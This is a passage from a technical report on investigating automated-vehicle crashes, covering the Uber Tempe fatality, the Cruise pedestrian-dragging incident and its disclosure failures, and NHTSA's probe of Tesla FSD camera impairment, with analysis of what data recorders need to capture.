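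The log makes it possible to estimate how much each of these choices mattered. The SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. The speeds below come from simple braking calculations that ignore brake response time.

| Response beginning 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| Actual response | 39 mph |
| Brake without delay, with the 5 m/s³ jerk limit | 30 to 35 mph |
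| Brake without delay, with a 20 m/s³ jerk limit | About 22 mph |
| Brake at 7 m/s² immediately | About 17 mph |
| Brake immediately at 0.92 g, the most the road allowed | Stops just short |

Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference, because under the original jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². The late prediction mattered more, because the SUV was 74 m away when Herzberg entered the left through lane and could have stopped with a gentle deceleration of 2.7 m/s².

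### Volvo's own automatic braking

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a human was driving, but Uber's design switched them off whenever the ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands.

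Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The system's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, provides some independent support. The same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

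Volvo's module for these systems recorded nothing about their operation on the trip because they were off. Investigators therefore had to rely on simulations and tests to estimate what the systems would have done.

### What the operator was doing

Uber had installed a camera facing the operator. The NTSB reviewed the video and found that while the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later occurred. She later looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the SUV hit Herzberg.

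The video did not show what the operator was looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of frame. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the ADS's status. The tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes and nothing that required any. She could still have been reading the screen, but the tablet was higher than the place she was looking. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The conclusion that her phone distracted her depends on all this evidence together.

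Investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was much better than in the forward-facing video. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which could have misled investigators into thinking that no driver could have seen her in time. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the SUV could see a colleague dressed similarly to Herzberg from 194 m. The test was easier than the real situation, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably expected to see someone.

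Using the positions in the ADS log, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of the SUV leaving the curve before the crash site would have prevented the collision. This figure is cautious because it subtracts the whole 2.1 seconds that the SUV needed to stop, even though a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed. With this correction, the driver could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking.

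### What speed and brake data would have shown

The SUV slowed from 44.7 to 39 mph in the last 2.7 seconds before impact. The ADS had planned this 3.6 seconds before impact because the route turned right at the next junction. With only speed, braking and steering data, investigators would have known that the SUV slowed, that someone turned the wheel just before impact and that the brakes came on 0.7 seconds after impact. They could easily have mistaken the slowing for a late response to Herzberg.

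| Conclusion | Source |
|---|---|
| The SUV slowed a little and hit Herzberg at 39 mph | ADS log and Volvo's modules |
| The ADS was driving until 0.02 seconds before impact | ADS log |
| The ADS detected her early but did not predict the crossing | ADS log |
| The ADS deliberately held back braking for a second | ADS log and Uber's account of the design |
| The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds | Inward-facing camera |
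| Her account was streaming a television show | Streaming companies' records |
| An attentive driver could have seen Herzberg in time | Site tests and positions from the ADS log |

Speed and brake data alone would have supported only the first of these conclusions. They would have been just as consistent with a failed sensor, a brake fault or an inattentive person driving without automation.

A conventional EDR might not have saved even those data. The airbags did not deploy, and the SUV was still travelling at 37 mph 0.7 seconds after impact, so it lost speed far too slowly to reach NHTSA's threshold for saving a record. The driver's seat belt tightened 1.7 seconds after impact, but this would not have triggered a recording because the tensioner was reversible.

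### Why Uber designed it this way

The log shows that the software held back braking, but not why Uber wanted it to. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms, in which the SUV would brake or swerve violently for a nonexistent hazard. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cited two anonymous sources at Uber who said the company had tuned its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. A log from one night cannot confirm this, so investigators would also need earlier versions of the settings and the engineers' reasons for changing them.

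Interviews and company records also showed that Uber could have foreseen the danger. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and their training covered such encounters. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even so, the software did not include jaywalking among the goals it used to predict a pedestrian's path.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to note the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Supervisors could review the inward-facing video but rarely did, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety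 division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. This result is good evidence that the sensors had captured enough information to avoid the crash, but weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber had revised it knowing about this crash.

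### Probable cause and the end of the programme

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It attributed these three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

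Green criticises this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that the operator's loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, and finds it inexplicable that the investigators still named her as the probable cause. Their own report supports part of his argument, concluding that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But she also chose to stream a television show, which Uber's rules prohibited. The log cannot show how to weigh that choice against the company's decision to rely on one poorly supervised person.

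Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test. The company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each vehicle and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It had also removed action suppression, allowed the ADS to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving group to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

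## How the Cruise vehicle misread a collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped for a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The taxi's ADS was driving with nobody on board. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona could connect to the taxi but did not watch it continuously. The Cruise software made its most serious error after the impact, when it misjudged which part of the car had hit her, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had failed before the impact by not predicting where a pedestrian would walk.

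Much of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) blacked out large parts of Exponent's report before filing both with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and drew safety-engineering lessons, which were outside the scope of both reports.

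### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The Cruise vehicle was waiting at a red light with a Nissan beside it on the left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise vehicle's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times and speeds below are Exponent's, except the first two speeds, which Koopman read from Exponent's graphs.

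| Seconds from impact | Cruise vehicle's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the ADS keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise vehicle's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise vehicle's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
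| −0.3 | – | The ADS classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her; the ADS registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The vehicle stops |
| 1.83 | – | It begins to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | – | Traction control intervenes |
| 5.8 | – | A wheel-speed check triggers a stop |
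| 8.8 | 0 | The vehicle stops for good |

The ADS had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise vehicle's own path, so the car did not slow down when the Nissan hit her. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the ADS began to lose track of her. It finally braked in response to "occupied space" ahead, without a reliable track of a person.

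Koopman also criticises the vehicle's earlier acceleration. It gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian spent in its lane, because the ADS correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a slower vehicle would have had more time to respond to what happened next.

### Could the vehicle have stopped in time?

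According to Exponent, the ADS could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that an immediate response would have prevented the impact, but that would leave no time for the sensors to detect her and the software to react. If the ADS reacted only to her landing, it could realistically have reduced the speed of the impact but not avoided it. Exponent did not estimate the size of that reduction.

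The Nissan's collision happened 2.1 seconds before that deadline, so the ADS would have had far more time if it had reacted then. The Cruise vehicle was roughly 23 m from the point of impact and, allowing half a second for a response, could have stopped with a gentle deceleration of about 1.6 m/s². Exponent nevertheless says the impact may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline.

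Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. But with the same correction for braking distance that the NTSB's Tempe calculation needed, a driver who responded to the Nissan's collision within about 2.3 seconds could have stopped. Some attentive drivers would have responded that quickly, though many would have taken longer.

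### Why the vehicle moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the vehicle had hit, where on the vehicle the impact was and how severe it was. After the most serious collisions, the vehicle made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After others, it pulled over to the outermost lane. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the aim was to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a crash. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to keep its vehicles moving.

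The software inferred the location of the impact from the tracked object's position just before contact, not from the impact itself. By then the vehicle's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the vehicle, so the software registered a side impact and commanded the vehicle to pull over.

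The software treated every object that was not a vehicle or otherwise large as a vulnerable road user, the category that includes pedestrians, so it would have responded the same way if it had recognised the pedestrian throughout. An investigator who had only the object classes might have blamed the lost "pedestrian" label, but the error that mattered was in her position.

There was also an error in the map. The vehicle had stopped in the outermost traffic lane, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb, so it was already where a pullover was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS did not accept the location as a stopping place. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Either error alone would probably not have led to the dragging, because a frontal classification would have led to an emergency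 stop and a correct map would have shown that the pullover was complete.

The ADS also had evidence that could have exposed the mistake. A front wheel had run over something, which activated the anti-lock brakes. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the ADS briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

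Koopman argues that the vehicle should have waited for remote assistance before moving. The wait would have been short, because staff were connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the vehicle was already dragging the pedestrian. Waiting helps only if the connection works and staff can see enough to judge the situation. Even so, a few seconds' delay after a collision that may involve a pedestrian seems worthwhile to avoid this outcome.

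### How a wheel-speed check ended the movement

The pedestrian's body resisted the vehicle's motion, and the vehicle's traction control intervened 3.8 seconds after the impact. The left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other three. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the ADS into what Cruise called a degraded state, meaning it had detected a malfunction and should limit or end the drive. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the vehicle had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

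Exponent found no sensor failure. The sensors correctly measured wheels turning at different speeds because a person was caught against one of them. The software's diagnosis was wrong, but it made the vehicle stop, which was the right action. Without that diagnosis, the vehicle could have continued for up to 100 feet, five times as far as it did, while searching for a place to stop. If the pedestrian had been trapped clear of the wheels, the wheel speeds might have matched and the check might not have stopped the vehicle.

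The vehicle also took another three seconds to come to rest, although Exponent describes the stop as immediate. At 7.7 mph or less, firm braking would have taken under a second. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, points out that Cruise's own definition of this degraded state called for gradual slowing, which fits the timing better. The vehicle came to rest with a rear wheel on the woman's leg (Koopman, 2024).

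With only the fault log, investigators would have looked for a broken sensor. Exponent could explain the event because it also had the speeds of all four wheels, the traction control status and the camera images. A recorder therefore needs to keep both a fault message and the underlying measurements.

### What the vehicle sent, and when staff saw it

Within seconds of the collision, the vehicle sent three seconds of low-resolution video, with sound, to the remote assistance centre. At 9:32 pm, about three minutes after the crash, it sent a sharper 14-second clip. This showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her into the Cruise vehicle's path, but ended before the pullover. For several hours it was the best recording that most of Cruise's staff had. Cruise gave a copy to the police, who in exchange let the company take the vehicle back to a Cruise facility instead of impounding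 it.

The recording that showed the whole event lasted 45 seconds and combined nine camera views. It stayed on the vehicle until staff began downloading it at about 1:30 am. Cruise had marked collision data as high priority for processing, and the recording was ready at 2:14 am. But nobody had set up an alert for it, and Cruise's system notified staff only when all the vehicle's other data had finished processing. As a result, nobody posted the recording to the company's crisis channel until 6:28 am, more than four hours after it was ready.

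Some people had learned of the dragging sooner. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two or three car lengths behind the vehicle and took more than 100 photographs and videos. In interviews with Cruise ten days later, one remote operator recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the vehicle was already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen that night. At 3:45 am, an engineering director worked out from the remote assistance data that the vehicle had moved again, and told colleagues he believed the pedestrian had been underneath. He and his colleagues received the full video two and a half hours later.

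This sequence shows why a recording must continue after the first impact. The second movement began 1.83 seconds after contact and ended at 8.8 seconds. SAE's data logger, which keeps impact data for at most 250 milliseconds after an event, would have stopped recording before the pullover. Its record would have shown a vehicle braking hard for a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. That was broadly what Cruise was saying that night.

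As in Tempe, a conventional EDR might have saved no data. Even if the vehicle's peak deceleration of 1.17 g had lasted 150 milliseconds, the speed would have dropped by only 6.2 km/h, which is below NHTSA's threshold. A longer fixed recording window would have captured this crash, but a 100-foot pullover could have lasted longer than the window. It would be safer to keep recording until the vehicle has stopped and can no longer move by itself.

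Post-crash evidence also exists outside the vehicle. Koopman notes that the investigations describe no methodical effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration, communication logs and other technical data beyond the download. This data would matter in a dispute over what the remote staff saw or which map version the vehicle was using.

### What Cruise showed and told regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. The briefers planned to play the 45-second video and answer any questions. An engineer shared the video from his home computer, over an internet connection that repeatedly failed.

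| Audience | What Cruise showed | Discussion of the dragging on 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | None |
| NHTSA | Full video, interrupted; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | None |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed; Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October | None |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times, without problems | Yes, after officials asked |
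| CPUC | Telephone call only; Cruise sent the full video on 19 October | None |

The meeting with city officials is good evidence that the recording was clear. The officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared seeing the car move again to a jolt of lightning.

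Cruise's plan to wait for questions was particularly weak in NHTSA's case, because NHTSA had emailed Cruise before the meeting to ask about the vehicle's control after the impact and whether the ADS or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. In Cruise's preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called the vehicle's movement after the impact the biggest issue. Yet at least two attendees of the NHTSA meeting recalled that the engineer stopped the video after the initial impact to answer questions and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the later movement.

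The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remember playing the full version, but one agrees with the DMV. A forensic examination of the engineer's computer showed that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but not which file he played. Although Cruise could reconstruct the crash to a hundredth of a second, it could not establish which video it had shown the DMV the next morning. Sending the DMV a dated copy of the file at the time would have settled the question.

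Two Cruise employees recalled telling the DMV that the vehicle had sought a minimal risk condition. Even if they did, no one could have learned from that phrase that a person was under the car. Cruise used the same term in its written answer to the CPUC and described the pullover, but again left out the dragging, which the CPUC had to discover from the accompanying video.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the reporting form asked for post-crash details. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, which a senior lawyer and the communications director were responsible for approving. In the second, Cruise stated that there was nothing to update. Cruise included the dragging only in the third report, in early November, after GM urged it to give a fuller account.

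Reporters saw less, only a slowed-down version of the 14-second clip, cut off at the moment of impact. Throughout 3 October, Cruise staff continued to tell them that the vehicle had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. That stop lasted 0.05 seconds. Senior managers had learned about the dragging that morning and decided not to correct the company's statement.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

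The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said the vehicle's behaviour raised doubts about whether others in the fleet could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had hindered its assessment of the fleet's safety by failing to disclose the pullover. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere.

NHTSA had by then opened an investigation into how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians, based on two crash reports and two public accounts of vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks. On 2 November, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It based this estimate on past driving data and simulations. Because its fleet had driven only a little over 5 million miles, the estimate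 depends heavily on how well the simulations represented rare collisions. Cruise said that with the updated software, the vehicle would have remained stationary after hitting the pedestrian.

In January 2024, Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case over its disclosures, and the CPUC later approved a fine of $112,500. That September, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise agreed with the US Department of Justice to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise also settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 726*.

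### Was the omission deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel attributed Cruise's failures to poor leadership, bad judgement, lack of coordination and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and openly discussed the dragging with city officials the same day. One of these agencies did pass the information on, and a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have had little reason to take that risk.

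The finding has limits. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Some former employees whom Cruise had laid off did not respond or declined to speak. The firm also heard second-hand that people inside Cruise were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and that one remarked the company had "dodged a bullet". It reasoned that relief afterwards does not prove a plan beforehand. That is fair, but someone who was relieved that a regulator had missed the dragging also knew that the regulator needed to be told. Cruise's later admission to the Department of Justice further weakens the innocent explanation, at least for the written report to NHTSA.

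In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith argues that Cruise's treatment of the press was the clearest wrong. He concludes that the company misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. The decision to leave a statement uncorrected supports his conclusion. Smith also considers it significant that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's, even though GM was also the firm's client and had pressed Cruise to correct its report.

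Koopman focuses more on what engineers should change than on intent. He objects to Cruise's emphasis on the Nissan driver, who hit the pedestrian and fled, because blaming that driver doesn't help identify faults in the robotaxi. He recommends that remote staff alert the emergency services themselves after any possible injury. In this crash a bystander called them, and there is no sign that Cruise did. He also advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the company as favourably as possible.

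The blacked-out passages make that hard to check. They cover much of how the collision software combined its sensor data, the part most relevant to the side-impact error. They even hide the number of cameras on the vehicle, and Smith asks what Cruise could gain from concealing it. Cruise said it had withheld only confidential business information. Other developers who want to know whether their vehicles could make the same mistake have to rely on Exponent's summary.

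## How a vehicle can tell that its cameras are impaired

A camera facing low sun keeps sending images at its usual rate, so it would pass Autoware's timing checks. NHTSA has been investigating failures of this kind since October 2024 in Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation system that Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead, so it has no radar or lidar to fall back on when glare, fog or dust obscures the view.

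### What NHTSA has found

NHTSA began with four crashes it listed in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had driven into an area of poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which according to Electrek (2026) is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the number of crashes had risen to nine, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have FSD, up from 2,410,002 in 2024.

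In mid-2021, when Tesla began phasing out radar, it created software to detect degraded cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's answers, it found more crashes with the same pattern. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

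Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though an earlier warning might not have prevented them. The update would apparently have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and the updated software.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA does not explain the limits, but if a company finds poor-visibility crashes by searching for its detector's flags, it will miss those in which the detector failed.

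The nine crashes also cannot establish a crash rate. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show whether FSD crashes more often in fog than human drivers do.

### Tesla's response

Most of Tesla's answers are confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company argued that publication would help competitors improve their technology and investigations, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. It asked for permanent confidentiality. NHTSA recorded in its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) that one later answer has no public version. Tesla made a similar *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for data on eight reported incidents. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely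 on NHTSA's short summaries.

NHTSA collected public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, about what FSD can do, including Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". In the summary that closed the first phase of its investigation, NHTSA (2026) also noted Tesla's statement that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If the term means using the camera sensor's raw measurements, the method could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it could not recover detail lost because a pixel had already reached its maximum value or because dense dust blocked the view.

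In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but it is weak evidence without the document's contents. The answers were due on 12 August, but according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the documents about radar and the detailed data on each crash.

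### Why fog is harder to diagnose than a dead camera

A simple timeout detects a camera that has stopped sending images. In fog the images keep arriving but contain less information, especially about distant objects. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance *V* at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast with the background. In uniform fog, the share of contrast left at distance *d* is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/*V*.

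Suppose visibility is 100 m and a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs about 115 m to stop. A vehicle 115 m ahead keeps only 3% of its contrast, while the road surface 10 m ahead keeps 74%. Much of the image can therefore look normal even when a vehicle at the stopping distance is almost invisible.

The software's output is also ambiguous. If its object list shows no vehicle ahead, the road may be empty or fog may be hiding one. Glare causes a similar problem in part of the image by driving pixels to their maximum value. Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it often appears as a blur that is easy to mistake for part of the scene.

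Engineers distinguish a faulty camera from one that works as designed but cannot see well enough. ISO 26262 applies to faults, such as a failure in the camera's electronics. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera cannot see through fog. Replacing that camera with an identical one would not help, so the manufacturer has to improve the design, restrict where the system operates, or make it recognise the condition and respond. Dirt is a borderline case because the camera still works and cleaning restores its view.

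The defect that NHTSA alleges is the failure to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately, not poor vision in fog itself. NHTSA excludes conditions that the vehicle can correct itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on.

A supervising driver who can see fog through the windscreen still needs a warning, because the driver cannot see how much information the software is getting from the cameras. A car that continues smoothly at the same speed appears to be working normally. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. An ADS would have to slow down or begin a fallback by itself.

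### Four ways to detect an impaired camera

The simplest method is to measure image quality. Software can calculate the contrast, the sharpness of edges and the share of pixels at their maximum value, preferably for each region of the image. These measures need little computing power and are easy to check afterwards. However, an unimpaired camera can also produce a low-contrast image of a plain concrete wall, or a bright, featureless image of a snow-covered road.

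A neural network can learn more complex patterns from images in which people have marked the dirty or blocked areas. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) compared networks that label every pixel with networks that label each tile of the image, and found that the pixel-level networks performed better. They also found imprecise labels and data leakage in WoodScape, a public dataset of images from car cameras. Leakage means that the training images contain information from the test images, for example because both sets include nearly identical frames from the same drive. A network can then score well by memorizing a scene, so earlier results on WoodScape may be too optimistic.

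A detector's error rates can vary widely with the test. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) presents a detector for surveillance cameras. In one stress test, it caught 92.5% of the impaired cases and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others. On a public dataset, it caught 67% of the kinds of impairment it was designed for, but only 1.6% of other kinds. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of normal footage, but a detector that averaged one every three hours would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A car camera is a harder case because its background changes constantly and it has no fixed clean view for comparison.

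Disagreement between sensors is a third sign. If radar indicates a vehicle 80 m ahead and the camera shows nothing there, one of them is probably wrong. It could be either, since radar can also produce false detections, such as reflections from a bridge. A car with only cameras can compare images from cameras whose views overlap. This may reveal dirt on one lens, but fog affects all the cameras at once, so they may all miss the same vehicle.

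Software can also compare the images with a stored map. If the map contains ten signs and poles between 50 and 100 m ahead and the cameras detect only three, visibility has probably fallen. The map helps to distinguish poor visibility from an empty road because it shows which objects should be visible. The comparison requires an accurate vehicle position and an up-to-date map, and it has to allow for lorries that block the view.

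### Why half the alarms may be false

Suppose a car's cameras are impaired in 1% of driving minutes, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but wrongly flags 1% of clear minutes. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the cameras are impaired for 100 minutes, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 clear minutes, so only 49% of its 194 alarms are real. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms because clear minutes are so common.

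| Impaired minutes | Impaired minutes caught | Clear minutes wrongly flagged | Missed per 10,000 minutes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 5 | 49% |
| 1% | 92.5% | 2.5% | 7.5 | 27% |
| 1% | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 88% |
| 20% | 95% | 1% | 100 | 96% |

The second row uses the error rates from the surveillance camera's stress test. In the third row, engineers have raised the detector's threshold, the score at which it gives an alarm. Most alarms are now real, but the detector misses six times as many impaired minutes as in the first row. The last row could represent driving toward a low sun, which a car can predict from its clock, position and heading. An alarm is more likely to be real in such conditions, although the detector may make more mistakes.

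Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the impairment has lasted for some time, but the car keeps moving during the wait. Suppose the car travelling at 25 m/s enters a fog bank with a stationary vehicle 150 m inside it. If the warning comes at the edge of the fog, a driver who needs 115 m to react and brake can stop in time. If the detector waits three seconds, the car covers 75 m before the warning, and a driver who reacts only to the warning will hit the vehicle at about 22 m/s (78 km/h).

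The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the car responds. A small increase in following distance does little harm, so engineers can set a low threshold for it. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers learn to ignore frequent chimes. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affects safety. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms more tolerable, but a driver who is looking away is also more likely to miss a real one.

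NHTSA has also asked Tesla how many true alarms, false alarms and misses two versions of its detection software produced, and what thresholds they used. NHTSA could use those figures to replace the invented error rates in this example with Tesla's own. It would still need to know how often the test images showed impaired cameras, because a test set in which half the images show fog will make the alarms look far more reliable than they are on the road.

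### What the car needs to log

Investigators need the detector's impairment score over time, along with its threshold and software version, to judge a failure later. If the car records only the status "degraded", they cannot tell whether the score rose gradually for a minute or jumped just before the crash. One score per camera each second takes up very little space, so a car could keep the scores for the whole trip.

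The log must also show which warning the driver received, when it appeared and whether it included a sound. NHTSA asked Tesla to count separately the visual alerts, the alerts with sound and the alerts that never reached the driver. An internal alert with no visible warning would indicate a different problem from a failure to detect the obscurity. NHTSA also asked for the intervals between the obscurity's first appearance, its detection, the warning and FSD's disengagement. Whether FSD or the human was in control at the end is often disputed separately.

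The images behind the estimate must be recorded because they are the only independent check on it. They should be as close as possible to what the software received, since video compression can remove the faint detail needed to tell whether a vehicle was detectable. In Tempe, the forward-facing video made the road look much darker than investigators found it. The images also need to begin before visibility deteriorated. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) counted crashes in which FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but the 2026 request shortened this to 15. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 375 m in 15 seconds, and it may have entered the fog well before that.

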